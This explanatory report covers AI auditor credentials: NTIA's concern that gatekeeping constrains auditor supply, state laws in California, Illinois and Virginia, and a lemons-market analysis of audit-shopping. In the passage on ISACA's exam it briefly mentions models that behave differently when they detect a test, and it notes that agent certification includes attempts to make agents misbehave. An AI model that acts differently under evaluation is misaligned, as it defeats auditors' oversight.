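# AI Auditor Credentials and the Supply of Evaluators

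## What is an AI auditor credential, and how could it reduce the supply of auditors?

An AI auditor credential is any formal recognition that a person or organisation is fit to examine AI systems and report on them. Governments and professional bodies are interested in these credentials because audit buyers usually cannot judge the auditor. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government found that certifications for this work already existed, but it could not easily judge their quality.

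A credential works by turning people away. If it turns away only incompetent or compromised auditors, buyers gain and nobody else loses much. But an exam can test the wrong things, a fee can be too high for a small firm, and an issuing body can have its own reasons to keep the profession small. In those cases, the credential also keeps out capable people, and fewer audits get done.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

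Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often use these words interchangeably. One example is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a hiring tool scores recorded job interviews and passes the highest-scoring candidates on to a recruiter.

An evaluation is any test or assessment of the system's behaviour, capabilities or risks, with or without a pass mark. For example, a vendor's engineer might run 5,000 old interviews through the tool and compare the scores of men and women, or a student might submit the same answers in different accents to see what happens.

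An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. For a hiring tool, the criterion might be that every group of applicants passes at no less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group, a rule of thumb in US employment law. An outside firm measures the rates and reports whether the tool complies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) reserves the word "audit" for independent work, but many people in the field also speak of internal audits.

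Assurance is the wider activity of measuring a system and telling others how far they can trust it. For the interview software, it includes the vendor's documentation, the audit, monitoring after release, and any summary given to an employer who will never see the code.

An audit can provide poor assurance even when the auditor is highly regarded. HireVue, which sells interview software, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue controlled the audit's scope. The auditors reviewed documents for a single candidate assessment without independently evaluating the data or the models, and HireVue made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the result. Yet respondents to the survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) named ORCAA's chief executive, Cathy O'Neil, most often as the "best in class"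 auditor. A credential for skilled people would presumably have gone to O'Neil without making the audit any broader.

### What a credential judges, and what force it has

The UK government considered three kinds of credential for AI auditors. It could certify or register individual practitioners who show the right skills, certify a process such as one firm's procedure for a bias audit, or have firms accredited. Accreditation means that an authoritative body (in Britain UKAS, the national accreditation service) confirms that an organisation can do the work competently and impartially. Certifying people requires training courses, and British firms mostly train their auditors in-house because useful courses are lacking. A certified process is hard to update as practice improves, and certification may suggest a consensus that does not exist. Accreditation requires technical standards to assess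 firms against, and there are still few.

Credentials also differ in legal force. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sorts US state rules by whether they restrict who may use a job title, who may do the work, or both. Its categories would apply to someone who audits hiring tools as follows.

| Credential | Reserves the title? | Reserves the work? | An auditor without it |
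|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | Yes | No | may sell audits, but not as a "certified" auditor |
| Compulsory registration | No | Yes | may not start before giving the state a name, an address and a list of services |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | may not sell audits |

A credential's name doesn't reliably show which row applies. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home actually holds a licence, since nobody may do the job there without it. "Registration" requires no proof of skill in the American scheme, but the UK government uses "professional registration" to mean an assessment against professional standards.

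Suppose a hundred people sell audits of hiring tools, and only forty pass the exam and pay the fee for a new credential. If the credential is voluntary, the other sixty can keep working. Cautious clients pay extra for credentialed auditors, other clients hire whom they like, and the number of audits on offer barely changes. It might even rise if the credential reassures hesitant clients. If the credential is a licence, the sixty have to stop. *Our Guild-Ridden Economy* (Kleiner, 2015), an economist's case against the spread of licensing in the United States, describes two ways a licence can push up prices. It restrains supply by making entry harder, and it can raise demand by suggesting that the service is better. Higher audit prices should lead some of the sixty to take the exam after all, so the lasting loss is probably fewer than sixty auditors. Evidence from licensed trades is needed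 to estimate how many fewer.

A mark can work like a licence without any change in the law. Some American health workers can practise without a certificate but need one before Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, will pay for their services. Something similar could happen in AI. techUK, a British technology trade association, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence in due diligence and that insurers consider assurance practices when deciding on cover. If enough investors and insurers insisted on a certified auditor, the sixty would lose most of their clients, even though they could still legally work.

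A full licence may not suit AI auditing. Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association reproduces, reserves licensing for work that could seriously harm the public, that practitioners do without close supervision, that the law can define clearly and briefly, and that does not consist mainly of things anyone may do. AI auditing plausibly meets the first two conditions, but it is hard to define. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found no consensus on how to perform an audit. The fourth condition is also doubtful, because any user can do a good deal of useful evaluation, such as asking a chatbot awkward questions and recording the answers.

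### Stringency and concentration

Stringency is how much a credential requires in study, experience, fees, independence or insurance. Concentration is how few bodies issue it, or how few firms hold it. Either can occur without the other, but people tend to conflate them because both can leave a field short of auditors.

American-style registration is about as easy to get as a credential can be, but the state is its only issuer. An AI equivalent might be a two-day online course that only one association may run. Almost anyone could pass, but the association could triple the fee, delay applications for a year, or reject a critic of its members, and applicants would have no other issuer to turn to. The opposite case would be a credential that any of twenty competing bodies may award, but that requires five years of audit experience, a hard exam and costly liability insurance. No single issuer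 could shut an applicant out, but most applicants would still fail to meet the requirements.

Counting issuers can also mislead when another body accredits them. UKAS has been accrediting a series of organisations to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and has twelve more applicants in a second group. A company seeking the certificate can therefore choose from several issuers, but they all answer to UKAS.

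Strict requirements can lead to concentration over time. The UK government warned that process certification is slow and expensive enough to keep smaller firms out. It cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms gave up because of the cost. Such a field ends up with a few large credential holders, even though nobody set out to limit their number. Strictness and concentration also need different remedies, because licensing more issuers doesn't fix an excessive insurance requirement, and a monopolist whose exam is made easier can make it hard again the next year.

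### The NTIA passage

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024 with Ellen P. Goodman as principal author, discusses the problem in its chapter *Ecosystem Requirements*. The passage begins by favouring credentials. It describes auditor certification as a part of the field "in need of development" and cites organisations that want it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants asked for professional licensure, ethical standards and outside inspection of auditors' work. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted certified auditors to be liable for false assurance. Both have an obvious interest in whether auditors are certified, though their proposals may still be right.

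Then the passage turns, and makes three claims in three sentences.

NTIA thought it possible that gatekeeping "unduly narrows participation". Participation could narrow even if the number of auditors stayed the same, for example if the field lost every journalist and community group. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats audits by researchers and civil society as a separate type and calls them vital. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns in its recommendations that accreditation should not exclude such people.

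NTIA wrote that if credentialling is "too concentrated or stringent", "it could artificially constrain the supply of ...". This is hard to dispute, because "too" already implies excess, but it is difficult to determine how much concentration or stringency is excessive. Evaluators are a wider group than auditors, so the concern also covers people who probe systems for flaws and never issue a formal conclusion.

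On quality, NTIA suggested that transparency about an audit's method and goals "may be the most important check". This does not follow from the other two claims, since one could accept that credentials keep good auditors out of the field and still doubt that many readers will check a published method. NTIA wanted transparency whether or not credentials exist. Its *Recommendations* (2024) proposed both that government help create auditor certifications and that auditors "show their work", especially where agreed standards are missing.

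NTIA's evidence for these claims is thin. It asked the public 34 questions in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments, according to the introduction to its 2024 report. About 1,250 came from individuals and 175 from organisations, of which roughly 48 per cent were industry, 37 per cent advocacy groups and 15 per cent academic or research bodies. The comments are a decent sample of opinion, but they include no experiment and no count of auditors before and after a credential. The report's sentences on participation and supply have no footnotes. The sentence on transparency has one, to a comment from the accounting firm PwC, but the words NTIA quotes there only list what an auditor's report should specify, such as the scope of the work and the type of assurance, and do not rank disclosure above credentials.

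NTIA could have better supported its claim about supply with a paper it already quotes. It cites Raji and colleagues as finding that research "strongly supports" training, standardisation and accreditation for AI auditors. In the same paragraph, they are much less favourable to licensing. They found mixed evidence on its benefits and substantial evidence that it reduces supply, and partly for that reason preferred accreditation through a professional organisation. They also wanted certification to extend to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists. All of this evidence comes from other occupations, though, and may not apply to AI auditing.

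Direct evidence from AI auditors is mostly about their attitudes. Of the 152 people who answered the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 56 had taken part in an audit. Respondents ranked formal accreditation of auditors among the bottom three of thirteen regulatory priorities. The auditors named unwilling clients and the cost of an audit as their biggest obstacles, which sounds more like a shortage of customers than of auditors. A limit on the number of auditors matters only when clients want more audits than the remaining auditors can do, which becomes more likely when laws make audits compulsory.

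### Independence, and what "artificially" means

Rules requiring auditors to be independent can also shrink the pool, for good reason. NTIA warned in the same chapter that demand for people who can evaluate AI and also meet the strictest independence rules could exceed supply, which might make audits more expensive, at least for a time. Looser rules would allow more auditors but might lower the quality of audits. The Mozilla Foundation had raised the point with the European Commission in 2023, when discussing the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. It said that few organisations were ready for work on that scale and that many of the likely candidates had industry ties. The AI company Anthropic told NTIA that the talent for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, is inside private AI labs. If so,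 an independence rule would exclude some of the most skilled people. Without the rule, though, clients may prefer to hire auditors who look less closely.

The word "artificially" matters in NTIA's sentence because a limit on supply is artificial when it goes beyond what competence and independence require. If forty of the sixty sellers shut out by the licence could not do the work, and five were financially tied to the vendors they audited, then excluding those forty-five serves the credential's purpose. The artificial limit is the exclusion of the other fifteen, who may have lacked an accounting degree, money for the fee, or the favour of the only issuer. Security checks are an arguable case, because they would exclude people who are both able and independent, but NTIA thought that the need to protect sensitive information might also justify certifying auditors. Sorting the fifteen from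 the forty is also difficult in practice, because it takes a measure of competence separate from the credential, and a field that has not agreed how to audit does not have one yet.

The remaining questions are empirical: how many practitioners entry rules exclude, how many of those were competent, whether the auditors who stay do better work, and whether publishing auditors' methods would have exposed the bad ones without entry rules.

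## Which credentials and laws decide who may audit AI today?

As of December 2026, almost anyone may sell an AI audit. The main exception is in the European Union, where for some products only a notified body (an organisation designated by a member state) may carry out the assessment required before sale. Three American states passed laws on AI auditors or audits in 2026, but only California's will bar unregistered auditors from working. That ban starts on 1 January 2029, and auditors can register by filing paperwork and paying a fee. Elsewhere, the company being audited mostly decides who is qualified to audit it.

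### California's compulsory register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Assembly Bill 1405 is the stronger of the two. Its enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering.

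Applicants must give a business name, contact details, the California laws they audit against, any certifications they hold, and a description of their services in no more than 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure, which is probably the hardest item. It must refer to any standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, though they may black out trade secrets. The agency will publish the entries with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

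The Act requires no exam, minimum experience or insurance. An auditor without certifications can leave that item blank, and the Act gives the agency no explicit ground for refusing someone who supplies everything on the list. Under the National Governors Association's classification, this is compulsory registration.

The annual fee may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but it could still be high if few auditors register. If the scheme cost $1 million a year and only fifty auditors registered, the cap would allow a fee of $20,000 each. The agency has not had to set the fee yet.

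Most of the Act's requirements apply after registration. An auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign a team with the necessary skills, and keep records for ten years. The report to the client must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in access. Auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous twelve months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

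These rules became looser as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have taken effect in January 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after the audit. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

The agency could also make the rules much stricter without another vote, because it may adopt further professional standards on competence, independence and conduct. The Act does not rule out demanding standards, so how strict the register becomes depends on regulations that the agency has more than two years to write.

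The Act gives accountants easier terms. Licensed accountants and accounting firms still have to register, but they count as meeting the Act's independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Their reports also count as compliant if they address the required subject matter. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. A machine-learning specialist who does the same work answers to the agency and can lose the registration. The easier terms are defensible because accountants already answer to a regulator and duplicate rules would be wasteful. But accountancy standards were not written to show that someone can test a model, and the concession saves effort for firms that already have large compliance departments.

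The ban may be weakly enforced. The agency can investigate complaints about registered auditors, and the Act's penalties are removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another authority. Removal can't deter someone who never registered, and the Act sets no fine for unregistered work, so a prosecutor would need to find a penalty in other California law.

### Does the ban reach academics, journalists and unpaid work?

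AB 1405 prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit", which assesses internal controls, processes or systems put in place for an AI system or model, where those controls are "necessary for compliance with state law". *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 overview by the American advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the ban more broadly, as applying to any AI audit.

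Universities, charities, journalists and unpaid evaluators are not exempt. The word "conduct" extends the ban beyond people who offer or sell audits. Whether an unpaid evaluator must register therefore depends on what they examine.

A university group might submit the same answers in different accents to the interview-scoring tool from the previous section and publish the scores. That is probably not a covered audit, even if the group concludes that the tool discriminates illegally, because the group is studying the tool's outputs and cannot see the vendor's internal controls. If the vendor invites a professor to check whether its bias controls satisfy California law, the professor probably has to register, even if the work is unpaid.

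Most journalism should fall outside the ban for the same reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the companion bill, *SB 813* (2026), cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS as outside scrutiny that worked. COMPAS is software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and ProPublica compared its predictions for Black and white people. A reporter could do that in 2029 without registering. The law is less clear for a reporter who obtained a vendor's internal documents and judged its compliance procedures, because the Act does not define "audit". Enforcing the ban against that reporter would raise an obvious free-speech objection.

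Outside reviews of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are harder to classify because many combine evaluation with assessment of the developer's controls. A group that measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon is evaluating the model, and probably doesn't need to register. But California already requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the same group checks whether a developer followed its framework, it is assessing controls that state law makes necessary, and probably does need to register.

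The Act is also unclear about in-house staff. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, a company's own compliance team would need to register but would not qualify. A court or the agency would presumably avoid that result, and the agency can settle the question by regulation.

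The narrow definition is still wider than the bill's original one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill then set standards for AI auditing under state statutes. California had no statute requiring an independent AI audit, and still had none when the Assembly committee published its analysis on 1 July 2026. The final definition depends on whether the controls are necessary for compliance, so it can cover audits that a company commissions voluntarily.

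California has therefore restricted who may do these audits before requiring anyone to buy one. Entry is so easy that a shortage of auditors seems unlikely. It is more likely that some small nonprofits or university labs will stay out because an annual fee, ten years of record-keeping and a published procedure are too much trouble for one review a year.

### California's optional designation

The companion law, Senate Bill 813, creates a voluntary higher status for AI auditors, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). To become an IVO, an auditor must be designated by the Government Operations Agency for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods to assess them. The Assembly committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors". The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to publish application requirements and designation criteria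 by 1 January 2028, but sets no deadline for the first designation.

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a system's risks, has people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. These requirements come closer to testing whether someone can evaluate a model than anything in AB 1405, but they still rely on paperwork. The agency could require applicants to find planted faults in a real system, but the law doesn't require it to do so.

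An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods and any relevant changes in its funding. Universities and nonprofits may apply, since SB 813's definition of an auditor includes both.

Designation would have been much more valuable under earlier drafts. In the original AI version of the bill, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, and developers could have used a certificate from one as a defence in injury lawsuits. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either benefit would have given developers little reason to hire anyone undesignated, so a voluntary credential could have worked like a licence. In the enacted version, an audit under a recognised standard counts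 only as relevant evidence in court, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

Only the agency can designate IVOs, so an applicant it rejects cannot try elsewhere. Before setting criteria, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things about testing models that officials don't, but IVOs will assess the engineers' employers, which may prefer criteria that suit familiar suppliers. The law helps by not limiting the number of IVOs, but it does not require the agency to designate more than one.

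### Illinois requires the audit and leaves the choice to the developer

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

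The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement applies to each company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later.

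The first draft of Illinois's AI bill contained very little about the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job. Legislators then amended the bill, with requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which the Act will cover.

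The final text would probably exclude the neighbour. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. The Act sets no minimum size for a financial interest, so owning even a few of the developer's shares would seem to disqualify an audit firm.

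Illinois has no register, exam or list of approved firms for AI auditors. The developer decides whether an auditor is competent, and the state can object only afterwards. The attorney general may sue a developer that fails to get the required audit, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Presumably the attorney general could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. The penalties apply to developers, so an incompetent auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a contract dispute.

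TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The complaint has merit because there is no agreed definition of competence to audit a frontier developer. But a certification written in 2026 could easily have locked in the wrong definition. The Illinois wording lets both a specialist laboratory and a large accounting firm qualify, provided each has access to the right people. It also lets a developer shop around for the least demanding auditor.

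The Act does make that choice visible. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer must also give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, but it may insist on confidentiality, on-site review and limits on taking notes. A small team across the country might find those security conditions harder to meet than the competence requirement.

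This auditor mainly examines the company. The audit covers whether the developer wrote the required framework, followed it and published the right reports, and how good its internal controls are. Someone could do much of this with documents and interviews. Judging whether the developer honestly assessed a dangerous capability takes more than that, which is presumably why the Act calls for experience with frontier-safety specialists.

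A developer may comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the Illinois requirement if the state's emergency management agency designates it for that purpose. The federal document's demands must be equivalent or stricter and must include independent audits.

### Virginia has enacted a study

Virginia's House Bill 797 is the easiest of these laws to overstate, because its final version only requests research. Delegate Cliff Hayes's bill began as a plan to license IVOs, and a committee substitute from 2 February, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have added an article on them to the state code. Legislators then replaced that text with the research request. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813, announced on 13 April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the measure.

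The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative study body, to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether measurable metrics exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It must examine licensing and which state agency could run the framework only if it recommends one. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

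The Act sets no requirements for auditors and doesn't stop anyone from working as one, but it may lead to the country's first true licence for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. Kutner (2026) reports in *Delegate* that Hayes said Virginia will regulate AI that year.

### Voluntary commitments by AI developers

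The most immediate demand for auditors comes from commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made to the White House. The accord they signed on 29 September 2026 had no deadlines, but they agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee review of its compliance by 31 January 2027.

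The accord is voluntary and does not define a qualified auditor. It also sets no date by which auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an accounting firm that has never tested a model, or with a specialist evaluator that has never given a formal audit opinion.

Anthropic had already proposed more specific terms in a June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly committee quotes. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The accord does not require any of the six companies to meet those terms.

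The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories commit to having both their own staff and independent external evaluators test these models.

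To qualify, evaluators need skill and experience in evaluating models and significant expertise in the particular risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The code doesn't require a certificate or include a list of approved evaluators. The developer picks the evaluator, and the Commission's AI Office can question the choice when it supervises the developer.

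A signatory may go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it looked early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

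That second exception addresses a shortage of evaluators, which none of the American laws does. It keeps a lack of qualified people from delaying a release, but it also gives a developer who would rather avoid outside evaluators a mild incentive to interpret "qualified" strictly and not search very hard.

The code has separate rules for research after release. Signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, publish the criteria for choosing among applicants, and not retaliate against people who test in good faith within set conditions. An academic can therefore get access without a professional credential, but must meet the developer's criteria.

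### Professional and market credentials

No law makes any of today's credentials a general requirement for auditing AI, and most of them test knowledge of procedures. The strictest is probably accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025. It applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard for which UKAS has been accrediting certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on the competence of audit teams, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation services check whether certifiers meet ISO/IEC 42006.

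A firm without accreditation can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a careful buyer may refuse them. The certificate covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risk. An auditor could assess that system well without testing a model.

ISACA, an international association best known for certifying IT auditors, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. It is open to people who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor, which normally requires five years of relevant work, although education can replace some of it. A machine-learning researcher without such a qualification would have to earn one before taking the AI exam.

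The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Candidates can show that they know what a bias test is for, but it takes practical work to assess whether they could design one for an unfamiliar system, or notice when a model behaves differently because it has detected a test.

The charity ForHumanity writes audit criteria, trains individuals to apply them and sets the exam, with separate schemes for different laws and uses. This route is more open to people from outside accountancy. Passing the exam mainly shows that someone can apply ForHumanity's own criteria.

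AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closest to examining how an actual system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that connects AI certification with insurance, launched it in 2025. An agent is a model that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Certification combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests, repeated while the certificate is valid, that include attempts to make the agent misbehave. However, the certificate is awarded to the agent, so it doesn't prove the auditor's skill.

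An employer will learn little from these about whether a particular person can evaluate a model. Any evaluations that person has published are better evidence.

### The gates in order

The table ranks requirements from weakest to strongest by what an auditor can't do without meeting them. California's register is therefore last, as the strongest, even though its entry requirements are among the lightest. The table omits AIUC-1 because its certificate goes to the audited agent, not the auditor.

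| Rule or credential | Applies to | Main requirement | Who decides | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | None | Legislature, after a study | No restriction |
| White House accord | Auditors of six companies | Undefined | Each company | No restriction |
| ForHumanity certification | Individuals | Exam on its own criteria | ForHumanity | May still audit |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | Individuals | Earlier audit qualification and exam | ISACA | May still audit |
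| California SB 813 | Organisations seeking IVO status | Technical expertise and independence | State agency | May still audit, but not as a designated IVO |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Competence and impartiality | National accreditation service | May certify, but without accreditation |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' external evaluators | Risk expertise, testing experience, security | Developer, under AI Office supervision | May not fill the required role |
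| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Auditors of the largest frontier developers | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest | Developer; attorney general may sue it | May not do the annual audit |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Anyone doing a covered AI audit | Registration, fee and conduct rules | State agency | May not offer, sell or conduct one |

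## What goes wrong if anyone may sell an AI audit?

If anyone may sell an AI audit, clients who want a careful audit may not be able to tell which auditors are careful, and clients who want an easy one can keep looking until they find it. Credentials can help a lot with the first problem but much less with the second, because qualified auditors also depend on clients for business and so still have a reason to be lenient.

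### How careful auditors lose the market

The usual economic argument for credentials started with used cars. The seller knows whether a car is good and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that this price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of mid-quality cars stop selling too. In Akerlof's model, eventually no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does.

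The same thing could happen to audits. Suppose thirty firms each audit one hiring tool a year, and clients can't tell the firms apart, so they pay what an average audit is worth.

| Firms | Cost of doing the audit | Worth to the client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thorough | $65,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 adequate | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 token | $5,000 | $10,000 |

An average audit is worth $50,000. Thorough firms would lose $15,000 on each job at that price, so they quit. The average audit from the remaining twenty firms is worth $30,000, which doesn't cover the adequate firms' costs, so they quit too. That leaves ten token firms selling $10,000 audits, although all thirty firms were offering audits worth more than they cost to perform.

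Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the loss of the honest business it drives out. He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

### When a minimum standard helps

If a licence now shuts out the ten token firms, the average audit among the remaining twenty is worth $70,000, so the thorough firms can cover their costs and stay. The market then has twenty auditors instead of the ten it would have had without the licence. The best reply to NTIA's worry about supply is that some of the auditors a credential excludes may have been driving others out of the market.

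The standard can also be too high. If only the thorough firms could pass, ten auditors would be left, and clients would lose the adequate audits, which were worth having. The total value of the audits minus their cost is $50,000 a year with no standard, $350,000 with the moderate one and $250,000 with the strict one.

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland used a general model to show that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of markets where buyers can't see quality, but that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to a summary of the model by the blog Healthcare Economist, licensing helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, they keep buying when prices rise, and better quality is cheap to supply. Compulsory AI audits would meet the second condition, since a developer covered by the Illinois law can't decide to skip a year. The third is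 doubtful, because testing a model properly takes a lot of time from highly paid people. Leland also accepted that certification would probably work better than licensing.

Later economists have been less favourable to minimum standards. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed that hidden quality generally causes a lemons problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. Showing that a market has a lemons problem therefore isn't enough to justify licensing.

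Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, model a market in which removing charlatans hurts clients. The supply of skilled people is fixed, and clients already pay less because they might be hiring a charlatan. When a standard removes some charlatans, the price rises to reflect the lower risk, which leaves clients no better off. But fewer sellers are competing, so the price rises again and clients end up worse off. Even a voluntary certificate has this effect in their model. Leland reached a different conclusion because he assumed higher prices would attract better producers.

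AI auditing will probably look more like Berk and van Binsbergen's market for the next few years. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, wrote that demand for AI audit talent far exceeds supply and that training people takes time. In the longer run, higher fees should draw in machine-learning engineers and accountants, making Leland's assumption more reasonable.

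Their model also counts only the buyers and sellers of a service. That is reasonable for most professions, but many people who rely on an AI audit never pay for one.

### Why audits are worse than used cars

Unlike most buyers, some companies that buy an AI audit would be quite happy with a bad one. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, while the report is meant to inform other people, such as the employer who buys a hiring tool, a regulator, or an applicant whom the tool rejects. The applicant has no say in who does the audit or what it covers, and may never learn of it.

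This makes the problem harder than the one Akerlof described. His used-car market would recover if buyers learned which cars were lemons, but learning which auditors are lenient would help clients find one if leniency is what they want.

*Outsider Oversight* cites studies of vehicle testing in which car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones, and were significantly less likely to return to an emissions station that had failed their car. Strict stations lose customers to lenient ones, so every station has a reason to become more lenient. The paper reports similar patterns in accounting, supply-chain audits and credit ratings.

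An auditor can be lenient without falsifying anything, by keeping the scope as narrow as that of the HireVue audit. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". The auditors did substantive work, examining the code and testing it on deliberately biased data. But Pymetrics funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an open letter from researchers who objected when the company marketed the study as a third-party audit.

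A company can even advertise a favorable test result without hiring an auditor. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Many of the objections to Clearview concern how it collected images of people's faces, which an accuracy test can't address.

In a comment that NTIA quotes, Mozilla called audits that companies buy mainly for show "audit-washing" and wanted governments to fix auditors' incentives first. *Outsider Oversight* argues that an audit may be no different from a company auditing itself when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards.

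These cases show that false assurance happens in AI, but not how often. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI companies drop a strict auditor for an easier one, and the evidence that clients systematically shop for leniency comes from other industries.

### What AI auditors report

The most detailed account of the field, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, was first published in 2022. Its researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations connected with AI auditing, surveyed the group and interviewed leading figures at ten auditing teams, companies and research bodies. The head of internal audit at a social media company told them there were "literally no standards". Only 7 per cent of the auditors surveyed said they used a standardised framework and set of tools.

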